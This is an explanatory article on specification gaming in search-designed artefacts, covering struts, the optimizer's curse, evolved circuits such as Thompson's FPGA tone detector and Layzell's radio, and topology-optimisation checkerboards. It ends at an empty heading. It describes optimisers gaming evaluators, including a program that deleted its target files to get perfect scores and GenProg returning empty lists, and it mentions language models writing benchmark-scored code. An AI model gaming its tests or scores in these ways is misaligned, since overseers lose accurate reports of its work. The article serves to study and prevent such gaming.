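# Specification gaming in machine-designed engineering artefacts, and how to write constraints that prevent it

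## How an optimiser treats a specification

Specification gaming occurs when a design meets its written specification, or scores well against it, in a way that defeats the specification's purpose. The term implies no intent. It applies to anything that a machine has designed by search, such as a bracket, an aerofoil, a circuit or a program. Documented cases range from a tone-detecting circuit that an evolutionary algorithm laid out on a chip in the 1990s to the GPU programs that language models now write for a benchmark to score.

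An optimiser is any automatic procedure that searches for designs with a better score. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, varies the better ones and drops the rest. A gradient method works out which small change would improve the score fastest, makes it and repeats. A language model in a feedback loop writes a candidate, receives the score and writes another. The language model has engineering knowledge from its training text, which the older methods lack, but selection still depends only on the score, so requirements the engineer had in mind but did not write down do not affect which candidate survives.

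### The design problem

In its standard form the task is to choose x, the list of dimensions and other choices that describe a design, so as to

minimise f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, for i = 1, …, m.

Here f is the objective, the quantity the optimiser minimises, such as mass, cost or delay. (Maximising a quantity is the same as minimising its negative.) Each gᵢ is a constraint, a condition that a design must meet to be allowed, whatever its score. For example, "stress at most 250 megapascals" becomes g(x) = stress − 250 ≤ 0. The optimiser works only with numbers from an evaluator, the simulation, test bench or measurement that scores candidates during the search, and has no access to the true f and g.

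The best design usually sits on the edge of what the constraints allow. If a design has margin on every limit and some small change would still lower f, the optimiser can make that change without violating a constraint, so the design was not the best one. The best design can have margin on every limit only where f itself has a minimum, as when an engineer tunes a radio filter to a target frequency. Mass and cost have no such minimum, since removing material always makes a part lighter. The optimiser therefore keeps reducing them until a constraint stops it, and the final design has no margin on at least one limit.

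Deleting one constraint from the list and running the search to its optimum again cannot make the best score worse. If the score improves, the new design must break the deleted constraint, because the first search would otherwise have found that design. The whole improvement therefore comes from the violation. If the score stays the same, the deleted constraint was not limiting the score, and the new design may or may not satisfy it.

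An unstated constraint is a condition that the engineer relies on but that neither the specification nor the evaluator contains. Its absence has the same effect as deleting a line from the specification. People who design by hand can usually leave such conditions unstated because they start from an earlier part that already meets many of them. An optimiser that starts from random numbers has no such part to start from. A weak search may also stop at a harmless design before it finds one that violates an unstated constraint, so improving the search can make the product worse.

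### A strut that meets its specification and collapses

A solid round steel strut, 1 m long and pinned at both ends, must carry 10 kN in compression. The engineer asks for minimum mass and sets one constraint, a maximum stress of 250 MPa. Stress is load divided by cross-sectional area, so the smallest allowed area is 10,000 N ÷ 250 N/mm² = 40 mm². The resulting strut is about 7.1 mm across and weighs about 0.31 kg.

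Anyone who has leaned on a thin cane knows what comes next. A slender bar in compression bows sideways and collapses well before the material itself gives way. Euler's formula puts the collapse load at

P = π²EI / L²,

where E is the stiffness of the material (200 GPa for steel), L the length, and I the second moment of area, which measures how far the material lies from the axis. For a solid round bar I = A²/4π, so P = πEA²/4L². With A = 40 mm² this comes to about 250 N, or 2.5% of the load. The rod would fail under a 26 kg sack.

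Setting P to 10 kN and solving for the area gives A = 2L√(P/πE), which is about 252 mm², a rod 17.9 mm across that weighs 2 kg. The stress in it is only 40 MPa, so the stress limit no longer determines the size. The buckling limit, which was missing from the specification, now does. At this load the two formulas give the same area at a length of about 16 cm, so a workshop that made only much shorter struts could have used the stress limit alone for years without a problem.

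The corrected rod is not ready to build either. It meets the new constraint with no margin, and Euler's formula assumes a perfectly straight bar loaded exactly along its axis. Engineers add a safety factor to allow for any bend or off-centre load in a real rod. The 252 mm² figure was calculated without one, so it is only a lower limit.

The word "solid" also constrained the design. If the optimiser can choose a tube, the original 40 mm² of steel, rolled into a tube about 32 mm across with a 0.4 mm wall, meets both limits on paper at the original 0.31 kg. That is a real improvement, of the kind people use optimisers to find. But every wider tube with the same area of steel also meets both limits at the same mass, so the specification ranks them all equally. At 200 mm across, the wall is 0.064 mm thick, thinner than printer paper, and the textbook formula for thin cylinders predicts that it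 will wrinkle at about 77 MPa, less than a third of the stress it has to carry.

### What the specification assumes about the world

Software engineers have a compact notation for what went wrong with the strut. It comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 paper *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*. R is the requirement, a condition that the customer wants to hold in the world. S is the specification, what the builder undertakes that the product will do. K is the set of domain assumptions, facts about the world that hold whatever the product does. The three should stand in the relation

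K, S ⊢ R,

in which the turnstile symbol means that R follows logically from K and S together. As Chopra (2012), in *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, recounts, Zave and Jackson count requirements engineering as complete once somebody has found a K and an S that satisfy R. Zave has since summed up the paper's position by calling the environment, where requirements are concerned, "the only thing".

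*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) adds that R must follow from the specification (S) and the assumptions (K) "with no further knowledge of the environment". Very few engineering documents would meet this condition. For the strut, R is that the load stays up, S is that the stress stays under 250 MPa, and the unwritten K is that steel bars fail only when the stress exceeds 250 MPa. R does follow from S and K, but K is only roughly true of stubby bars and badly false of slender ones. In these terms, a design games the specification when it meets S in a case where K is false or incomplete.

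The gap can do harm even without an optimiser. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. To prevent deployment in flight, its ground spoilers and thrust reversers stayed locked until the shock absorbers on both main landing gears had compressed. The wheel brakes could not work until the wheels had spun up to the equivalent of 72 knots. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) found that the right gear touched down 770 m along the runway and the left one about 9 seconds later, at 1,525 m. The spoilers and reversers started to work only then, and the wheel brakes about 4 seconds after that. Two people died. The logic met its specification, S, throughout. Its assumption, K, that an aircraft on the runway has both gears compressed and its wheels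 turning, did not hold for an aircraft banked against a crosswind on standing water. The investigators also faulted the crew, who landed fast and with more tailwind than the manual allowed, so the false assumption was one cause among several.

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the relation with a simplified version of this accident. They advise students to consider each assumption in K and decide whether the system should guard against its failure, given how likely the failure is and how serious it would be. This is sound advice for designs made by people, but an optimiser makes the likelihood hard to judge. How rarely an assumption fails in ordinary use is a poor guide to how often it fails among designs that a search has picked for their scores. It took a storm front to reach the gap at Warsaw, but a search reaches such a gap whenever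 designs there score better. They often do, since breaking a physical limit that the evaluator leaves out doesn't lower a design's score.

### Why the winning score is too high

Even if the requirements are complete and the evaluator's errors average out to zero, the winning design's score will still tend to be too good. Choosing the top score selects for favourable errors as well as for good designs. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

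Ben-Haim (2019) gives a two-line proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. It compares the winner, which has the highest score, to the design that is truly best. The winner's score is at least as high as the best design's and its true value is no higher, so its score overshoots its true value by at least as much as the best design's does. The best design's overshoot is zero on average, so the winner's average overshoot cannot be negative, and in practice it is positive whenever luck can change which design wins.

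The more candidates an optimiser compares, the more the winner's score tends to overshoot its true performance. If N designs are equally good and the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average overshoot is the expected maximum of N random draws from that distribution. Smith and Winkler put it at 0.85σ for three designs and 1.54σ for ten. The same calculation gives about 2.5σ for 100 and 3.2σ for 1,000. If a simulation predicts the strength of a bracket with a standard deviation of 5%, the best-scoring of ten equally strong brackets will on average look about 8% stronger than it is, and the best-scoring of a thousand about 16%. A 10% safety margin would cover the average overshoot for ten candidates but not for a thousand.

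The overshoot is largest when the designs are equally good. When one candidate is clearly better than the rest, it tends to win on merit and luck matters less. For three designs, the overshoot is 0.85σ when their true values are equal, 0.54σ when they lie one σ apart, and 0.07σ when they lie three σ apart. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives these figures. A simulation error in the original paper had made the effect fade much faster (0.22σ at a spacing of one σ), and Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old table. Errors that the candidates share also shrink the overshoot, because a mistake that raises every score equally does not change which design wins. Late in a search the candidates are often near-copies, so their true values are close, which increases the overshoot, and their errors are similar, which reduces it. It is hard to say in general which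 effect is larger.

Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as a noisy reading, adjusting it towards the value expected beforehand, and choosing by the adjusted scores. In their model, this removes the bias completely. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions, and it is not obvious where they would come from for a new kind of design. A cruder fix is to measure the chosen design again with independent error, since the second reading played no part in the choice.

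Assuming normal errors is optimistic in one respect, because the overshoot then grows very slowly with N, reaching only about 4.9σ for a million candidates. Simulators tend to be accurate over the familiar range of designs but very wrong in a few unusual regions, where the σ measured on ordinary designs no longer limits the error.

### Missing requirement, wrong model, corruptible measurement

Specification gaming occurs often in digital evolution, in which researchers run evolutionary algorithms on simulated creatures, programs and other digital objects. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field. The cases of gaming among them have three sources, each of which needs a different fix.

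One source of specification gaming is a missing requirement. An evolutionary algorithm designed a lens system that met the formal specification and beat two families of supposedly near-optimal solutions by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The specification did not limit the lens's size, and there is no sign that the optics were miscalculated. MIT Lincoln Lab tested GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolution, on a broken sorting routine. The tests checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg made the routine return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Adding a constraint would fix both problems, whereas a more accurate evaluator would not.

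A different problem arises when the specification includes a requirement but the evaluator's model is wrong, so it computes the wrong value for that requirement. Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in the 1990s, scored them on how well they swam in simulated water. His simulator at first used Euler's method, which assumes that velocity and force stay constant over each small time step. For a mass on a spring, this multiplies the energy by 1 + ω²h² at every step, where h is the length of the step and ω the frequency of the oscillation. The gain is negligible for slow movement but compounds rapidly for fast movement. Some of Sims's creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated error drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

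Robert Feldt's case, from 1997, is closer to ordinary engineering. Feldt was evolving control software for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. The software had to vary the pressure on two drums so that the aircraft stopped quickly without excessive force on the hook, the cable or the pilot. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They braked so violently that the computed force was too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero, which earned a perfect score because it meant no stress on anything. The written objective was reasonable, and the evaluator was correct for every braking force that a sensible engineer would have tried, but the search went outside that range.

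Fixing one fault in a model can expose another. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model that the physicists had vetted. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists ruled that out and reran the search, but the new winner broke another physical law, and they then ended the collaboration. Engineers can guard against a wrong model by checking the winning design with a method that does not share the model's faults, ideally by building it.

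The last source is a corruptible measurement, where the design can act on the evaluator. In one experiment, programs scored better the closer their output came to target answers stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once, from programs that were plainly broken. One of them had deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when it found no file. Unlike Feldt's controller, which got a false score only for itself, this program also changed the scores of all the other programs. Storing the files where candidates could not write to them would have prevented this, but a tighter specification of the output would not.

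Some cases fit more than one category. When experimenters capped the processor time a candidate could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. One can call this either a missing limit on elapsed time or a poor model of a runaway program.

Lehman and colleagues' collection is good evidence that specification gaming is widespread, because many separate groups have encountered it in unrelated simulators, on problems from lens design to program repair. It does not show how often gaming happens. The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and picked 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody recorded how many runs over the same decades ended in ordinary results. The anecdotes are also a poor count of gaming cases, because people send in their best stories and many of the 32 describe valid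 but unexpected solutions or resemblances to biology. Other cases are missing, since researchers usually fix such a bug and publish only what came afterwards, and a flawed design that nobody noticed never becomes an anecdote. Lehman and colleagues think that a gap between what they meant to select and what they did select is probably the most common surprise in their field. They are well placed to judge, but to measure a rate, someone would have to define a set of runs in advance and inspect every winner.

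## An evolved tone detector and an evolved oscillator that depended on their surroundings

Engineers usually deal with a faulty simulation by building the design and measuring it. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a real chip. He scored every candidate by its measured output, so none could score well because of a modelling error. But he took every measurement in one corner of one chip at a nearly constant temperature, and the finished circuit worked less well when he changed the location or the temperature.

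### A tone detector with no clock

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an experiment on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and wiring an engineer can change from software. The chip had 64 × 64 cells, and the evolutionary algorithm controlled only a 10 × 10 corner of them. Each cell could compute a simple logic function of signals from its four neighbours, pass signals straight across, or do both. Each cell's configuration took 18 bits, so a complete design was a string of 1,800 bits. No setting of those bits could damage the chip, so Thompson did not have to forbid any.

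The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 V for one and 0 V for the other. This is easy with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, because either gives the circuit something to time the wave against. Thompson allowed neither, and many people told him it couldn't be done. A cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds and one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, so the cells had to measure times some 200,000 times longer than their own delay.

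The search started from 50 random bit strings. In each generation the algorithm kept the best circuit unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents that it picked by rank, splicing two parents together 70% of the time and flipping 2.7 bits per string on average. To score a candidate, the equipment loaded it onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts in random order, five of each tone, and integrated the output voltage over each burst. The fitness was

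fitness = (1/10) · |k₁ · (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ · (sum of the five 10 kHz readings)|.

This is large when the average output differs greatly between the tones. Because it is an absolute value, either tone can get the high output, and the best circuits switched which tone got it partway through the run.

Thompson needed the precise constants k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973 to stop an early case of specification gaming. A circuit that simply wires its input to its output is high half the time for either tone, so it should score zero. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. The constants imply that a plain wire read about 0.7% higher at 1 kHz. With both constants set to 1, the wire earned a small score, and Thompson found that the search could not get past it. He measured the effect and chose the constants so that a wire scored zero.

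A pass-or-fail score would not have worked either. In earlier experiments, Thompson had checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates logic 0 from logic 1, and those runs failed. The search needed a graded score that gave credit for small improvements, but that score also rewarded circuits for using the wire.

After 220 generations the best circuit still mostly copied its input. By generation 2,800 the only remaining defect was rapid glitching on one tone, and the last stray pulses disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks at about five seconds per candidate. By then the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 V with no visible delay.

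### Cells with no path to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that froze cells at constant values and left them frozen if this did not worsen the circuit's performance. Some effects were so slight that he had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes to see them. He could eventually freeze all but 32 of the 100 cells at the same time.

Some of those 32 cells had no connected path to the output. Freezing one of them in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a short delay. Another, at the bottom right, had a logic function that fed nothing, yet freezing that function badly degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells acted on their neighbours through the power wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell attributed the circuit's timing to a subtle analogue property, possibly parasitic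 capacitance, the small unintended store of charge that all wiring has. Thompson had deliberately left out the rules that conventional digital design uses to stop such effects from mattering.

During the run the chip's case had stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C. At that temperature the finished circuit's output was steadily high for inputs above 4.5 kHz and steadily low for inputs below 1.6 kHz, which left a comfortable margin for both the 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60 W light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. The switching frequencies shifted because the circuit could measure time only against its own components, whose speed changes with temperature. At 43.0 °C the output for the 10 kHz tone kept dropping briefly to 0 V, and at 23.5 °C the output for the 1 kHz tone kept jumping briefly to 5 V. Thompson had imagined using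 a circuit like this to decode data sent over a telephone line, where such pulses could corrupt the data.

Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the original region, its best circuit also lost some of its score, and another member again did better.

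Later accounts tend to overstate these results. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, write that the circuit used 100 logic gates, but that is the number of cells available to the algorithm, and the circuit needed only 32 of them. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, a review of the field, describe the design as not portable, even to another area of the same chip. A reader could easily take that to mean the circuit stopped working when moved, but the measured loss was 7%. The 1996 paper reports no trial on a second chip. Thompson raised the question of whether the circuit would work on one, and used the second region of the same chip to investigate it. A later trial on another chip of the same type found worse performance. A 7% loss could still rule the circuit out for a product, but the 1996 results do not describe a circuit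 that works in only one area of one chip.

By Thompson's own lights none of this was a failure. He wanted evolution to use the physics of silicon freely, without the simplifications that human designers need to keep a problem manageable. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of temperatures that the population had met, and he thought nobody could reasonably expect more. So whether the circuit games its specification depends on whose purpose counts. It served Thompson's. It would have defeated the purpose of an engineer who planned to put it in ten thousand modems, and the unstated constraint in that case is that the circuit must work on other chips and at other temperatures. A sentence that excludes the 1996 result would be:

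"The output shall be a steady 5 V for one tone and a steady 0 V for the other, in any 10 × 10 region of any chip of this type, at every case temperature from 0 to 70 °C and every supply voltage from 4.75 to 5.25 V."

The limits are only examples, but the light-bulb test alone would fail the evolved circuit against them.

### Scoring each circuit on several chips

Nobody can test a circuit on every chip of a type, so the evaluator has to use a sample. Thompson proposed running each candidate simultaneously on about ten nominally identical chips from separate production batches, with heat pumps holding them at different temperatures and a range of supply voltages. This would take no extra time, and the candidate's score would depend on how well it coped with all the conditions. He did not promise success, since ten chips cannot cover every combination.

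He tried a version of this in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). As Gordon and Bentley describe the work, he listed the factors that had disrupted the original circuit, including temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture, nearby electronics and position on the chip. The limits on these factors define an operating envelope, the range of conditions under which a design must work. He then evolved the final population from the first experiment further on five chips held at the edges of that envelope. Some robustness evolved in four of the five cases.

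The result in Thompson and Layzell (2000), *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, was much stronger. Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos*, a student report on that paper, give the details. Each candidate ran on four chips that differed in manufacture, temperature and power supply, and its fitness was the lowest of the four scores:

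F = min(E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄).

Taking the minimum score across chips matters because a circuit that scores 1.0 on three chips and 0.2 on the fourth still averages 0.8. Each chip's score also included a penalty for extra switching at the output during a burst, with a weight that started at zero.

The resulting circuit worked on all four chips. It ran for 24 hours without an unwanted transition and still worked at −50 °C. A standard circuit simulator reproduced its behaviour from a purely digital description, which suggests that the circuit no longer relied on the physical quirks of individual chips. The one weakness Silva and Floriano mention is that the output took several cycles to respond to a change of tone, when half a cycle would have been ideal.

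The harsher scoring may not be the only reason for the improvement. Thompson and Layzell also gave the chips a 6 MHz clock signal from a crystal, which was available to the cells as an optional input. A crystal's frequency barely changes with temperature, so the clock provided a stable reference that the 1996 circuit had lacked. Separating the two effects would require a run with the clock and only one chip. Still, if every test takes place at about the same temperature, a circuit that keeps time with a crystal has no scoring advantage over one whose timing drifts with temperature.

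### An oscillator that amplified a nearby computer

In his own experiment, Paul Layzell wanted an oscillator that runs at a precise 25 kHz without capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip in large sizes. He built what he called an evolvable motherboard, a grid of electronic switches that can connect plug-in components in any combination. The components were ten transistors. Bird, Layzell and colleagues report in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* that the board had about 1,500 switches and that a computer could reset them all in under a millisecond.

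A converter turned the frequency of the output into a voltage, and the computer took 20 readings, one every tenth of a millisecond. The score that Bird and Layzell give is

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f is above 60 Hz,

fitness = a otherwise.

Here a is the average amplitude of the output, f its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings, and k a constant. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is exactly right. The ratio f_min / f_max equals 1 when the frequency is perfectly steady and falls as it varies more.

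The lone *a* at the front gives credit for any output at all, even noise. Layzell included it to get the search moving, because transistors oscillate only under precise conditions that random wiring almost never produces. Preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation had confirmed this. He had also anticipated that mains hum, which is at 50 Hz in Britain, could leak in from outside, and he set the 60 Hz threshold to exclude it.

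Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of 25 kHz and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. They were the first oscillators evolved directly in hardware to reach their target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a signal of 10 to 50 millivolts with an unstable frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The waves were steady enough over the 2 milliseconds of a test to earn a good score.

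To pick up a radio signal, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and they led to an open switch whose resistance of at least 100 million ohms made the input sensitive enough. Many of the non-oscillating circuits showed evidence of this high resistance. Their output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand close to the board, stayed up while the hand was there, and fell if the person was earthed. Only an input with a very high resistance reacts like that.

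The hand test shows that the circuits were sensitive to their surroundings, but it does not identify the computers as the source. Bird and Layzell hedge this point with "it seems", and they report no trial with the computers switched off. Still, their explanation fits everything they observed, and a high-gain amplifier with an aerial would very likely pick up something in a room full of PCs.

Two published versions of the story need correcting. A sentence in the 2003 article by Bird and colleagues suggested that the researchers had made the aerial themselves. The journal had introduced this error in editing, and it published an erratum attributing the arrangement to the evolved circuits. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes the computer's hum passing through the circuit into the attached oscilloscope. However, the score came from the frequency converter, and the researchers used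 the oscilloscope to discover the problem. Layzell told the magazine that he felt "a mixture of respect and humor".

The unstated constraint was that an oscillator must generate its own signal. The check on finished circuits caught the radios anyway, since none of them reached 100 millivolts. That was partly luck, because a better amplifier, or a stronger transmitter next door, could have passed. A safer sentence would be:

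"The circuit shall itself generate a signal within 1% of 25 kHz, at 100 millivolts or more, for at least one minute, inside a closed metal box with nothing attached except a battery and the stated load."

The constraint includes the battery and the stated load because of other problems in Layzell's experiments. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in. Its 10-million-ohm input gave them a path to 0 V, and a simulation with a resistor in its place confirmed that they needed it. Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even though the laboratory had good power supplies and mains filtering. Reloading the same design started them again, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that this order left a particular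 charge somewhere in the circuit. Testing in a metal box would not reveal this dependence on the initial state, so the specification would also have to require the circuit to start from any initial state.

The ten successes were also less secure than the headline figures suggest. The circuits ran at 25 kHz on that board with those transistors, but when the researchers swapped the transistors for nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%, against a tolerance of 1%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected did not oscillate.

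Bird and Layzell, like Thompson, saw value in this freedom. They presented the radio as a new kind of sensor that a simulation could hardly have produced, because a programmer must decide beforehand which outside influences to simulate. A test on real hardware includes every influence in the room, known or not. This avoids simulator errors, but it also prevents the engineer from listing what the winning design may depend on.

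### The same dependence in other laboratories

Similar results appeared outside Sussex. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes circuits, also evolved on FPGAs, that scored as close matches to their target frequencies but were running at a multiple of them. They scored well because of aliasing, which happens when a measuring device samples a fast signal too rarely and records a slow one. If the device takes 1,000 readings a second, for example, a wave at 1,100 Hz gives exactly the same readings as one at 100 Hz. The circuits' frequencies also changed with temperature and from chip to chip. Layzell's converter measured frequency directly, which prevented this kind of aliasing.

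Whitley and colleagues returned to the subject with modern chips. They first loaded one hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model, and its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. It gave no output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz, on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output died, though it recovered on cooling. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the circuit took several minutes to start because it first had to warm up.

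This is much worse than Thompson's 7%, although the comparison isn't fair because the circuits and chips were different. The evolved oscillator was hardly usable even on the chip it evolved on. The score depended only on the number of pulses in one second, and the winning circuit produced them at irregular intervals, with a count that was off target by as much as 100 Hz. Whitley and colleagues suspect, among other possible causes, that the one-second test was too short. Their formula also had no term for even spacing, which Layzell's measured with f_min / f_max.

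## Structures and aerofoils that exploit the simulation model or a missing load case

Engineers who optimise structures and wings usually score candidate designs in simulation, because they can't build and load-test thousands of them. The simulation can overrate a shape that would fall apart if built. It can also be accurate but cover only some of the loads or speeds the product will be exposed to. Both problems are well documented in topology optimisation, a method for deciding where a part should have material and where it should have holes.

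### Placing material cell by cell

The engineer marks out a space, fixes the supports and loads, and sets how much material the part may use. The software divides the space into small cells and gives each one a density ρ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). The usual objective is compliance, the work that the loads do as the part deforms. A stiff part moves little under its load, so low compliance means high stiffness. In the form that Lazarov, Wang and Sigmund (2016), in *Length scale and manufacturability in density-based topology optimization*, use for their examples, the problem is to

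minimise fᵀu subject to K(ρ)u = f, vᵀρ ≤ V*, 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 1.

Here f lists the forces at the corners of the cells, u lists how far those corners move, and K is the stiffness matrix that the simulation assembles from the cells. The list v holds the cells' volumes, and V* is the limit on material.

A real cell is either solid or empty, but gradient methods need densities that can change gradually. To make intermediate "grey" densities a bad bargain, the standard formulation sets each cell's stiffness to

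E = E_min + ρᵖ(E₀ − E_min),

where E₀ is the stiffness of solid material, E_min is a tiny value that keeps the equations solvable, and p is the penalty exponent. With p = 1, a half-dense cell gives half the stiffness for half the material, and the best design has large grey areas. With the usual p = 3 it gives only an eighth, so the optimiser gains by gathering the material into solid cells.

### Why a checkerboard looks stiff

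On a simple mesh, this method often produces regions where solid and empty cells alternate in a chessboard pattern, so the solid cells touch only at their corners. The pattern is remarkably stiff in the simulation, but in reality a contact with no width can't carry a load, because any force through it would cause infinite stress.

The error comes from the simplest square finite element, which stores displacements only at its four corner nodes and interpolates between them. Two solid cells that meet at a corner share a node, so they move together there as if welded. The element's edges also stay straight, so the element cannot represent the sharp local deformation around a corner contact.

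The simulation overestimates the stiffness of a large checkerboard, giving it half the stiffness of a fully solid sheet in every direction. If the checkerboard is stretched evenly, so that every node moves in proportion to its position, every solid cell carries the same stress. Each node belongs to two diagonally opposite solid cells, which pull on it equally in opposite directions, and to two empty cells, which hardly pull at all. The forces balance, so the even stretch is the simulation's solution. Because half its cells are solid, the checkerboard stores half the energy that a solid sheet would under the same stretch, and stiffness is proportional to that energy.

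When p = 3, a uniform grey sheet with the same amount of material has an eighth of the solid stiffness, so the penalty on grey makes a checkerboard look four times as stiff as the grey it replaces, or half as stiff as solid material. A real sheet that is half holes and equally stiff in all directions can have at most a quarter of the solid stiffness (the Hashin–Shtrikman bound). Parallel bars reach half, but only along their length.

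Díaz and Sigmund (1995), in *Checkerboard patterns in layout optimization*, traced checkerboards of strong and weak material to an error in the finite-element model. They computed the checkerboards' effective properties while allowing only the displacements that a finite-element mesh can represent, and found that this restriction made the stiffness artificially high with four-node elements. The specification did ask for stiffness, so no requirement was missing; the model was wrong, as it was for the simulated swimmers that gained speed from accumulated numerical error.

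Eight-node elements model the structure more accurately because an extra node in the middle of each edge lets the edge bend. This removes most of the false advantage of checkerboards, although they can return if the penalty exponent is high. On a large two-dimensional mesh, using these elements triples the number of nodes, which slows every simulation.

Sigmund and Petersson's *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* describes a problem called mesh dependence. When an engineer refines the mesh and runs the search again, the result may be a different and much more intricate structure. The simulation may be accurate, since many thin members can be stiffer than a few thick ones of the same total mass. Each finer mesh allows thinner members, so there is no best design to converge to. The specification lacks a minimum member size based on what the workshop can make.

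### Filters, thresholds and thinned copies

A density filter deals with both problems. It replaces each cell's density with a weighted average over all cells within a radius R, with weights that fall steadily to zero at that distance. The simulation uses only the averaged densities. If R is 1.5 cells, the solid and empty cells of a checkerboard come out at about 0.48 and 0.52, an almost uniform grey that the penalty discourages. If the engineer sets R in millimetres, refining the mesh no longer allows finer detail.

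But the filter turns every edge into a grey band. Lazarov and colleagues optimised an L-shaped bracket that could fill half of its space, and measured greyness as the average of 4ρ(1 − ρ) over all cells, which is 0% if every cell is solid or empty and 100% if every cell is half dense. With a filter alone, the greyness was 20% and the compliance 201.5. They then added a projection, which pushes the averaged densities towards 0 or 1. Three versions of the projection reduced the greyness to between 0.9% and 2.6%, and the compliance to between 128 and 150.

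Some of that improvement exists only in the simulation, because the penalty underrates the grey material in the filtered design. But grey material has to become either metal or air before manufacture, and Lazarov and colleagues warn that this conversion can destroy the benefit of optimising. Projection does not always remove the grey material either. In a heat sink, where grey material improved the objective, projection reduced the greyness only from 42% to between 15% and 33%.

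Projection can also impose a minimum feature size. One version makes a cell solid if its averaged density is above zero, so every solid feature is at least as large as a circle of radius R. This version does not constrain the holes, which can still have sharp corners where stress concentrates. The opposite version sets a minimum size for holes but not for solid parts.

Gaps in the simulation model matter most for compliant mechanisms, which are one-piece devices that move by bending. In a gripper, for example, the best-scoring design often has hinges where two solid regions barely touch, since a thin hinge bends easily and never breaks in the simulation. A small manufacturing error at such a hinge can leave the real gripper in pieces.

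Wang, Lazarov and Sigmund (2011), in *On projection methods, convergence and robust formulations*, proposed scoring three versions of each candidate. All three come from the same averaged densities, but with different thresholds for what counts as solid. A high threshold gives an eroded copy with thinner members, a middle one gives the design for manufacture, and a low one gives a dilated copy with thicker members. The optimiser then works on the worst of the three scores:

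minimise max(J_eroded, J_intermediate, J_dilated),

where J is the objective. A hinge one cell wide disappears in the eroded copy, so the mechanism falls apart in the simulation and scores terribly. A narrow slot that the mechanism needs in order to flex closes up in the dilated copy. The 2011 paper reports that simple projection does not make the fine details settle down as the mesh gets finer, whereas this formulation does. Lazarov and colleagues later added a condition, which is that the minimum size holds only if all three copies have the same arrangement of members and holes.

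For parts made by etching, the copies also describe real manufacturing errors. Qian and Sigmund, in *Topological design of electromechanical actuators with robustness toward over- and under-etching*, applied the method to devices whose members come out too thin if the etching goes too far and too thick if it stops short. A purchaser could write the same condition without mentioning any algorithm:

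"The part shall meet its stiffness limit with all its free surfaces moved inwards by 0.1 mm, and again with them all moved outwards by 0.1 mm."

The method needs up to three simulations per step instead of one. If the only objective is stiffness under fixed loads, one simulation of the eroded copy is enough, because removing material never makes a part stiffer. The finished part also has a worse nominal score because the method excludes every thin member, including any the workshop could have made with care.

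### A design for the wrong load

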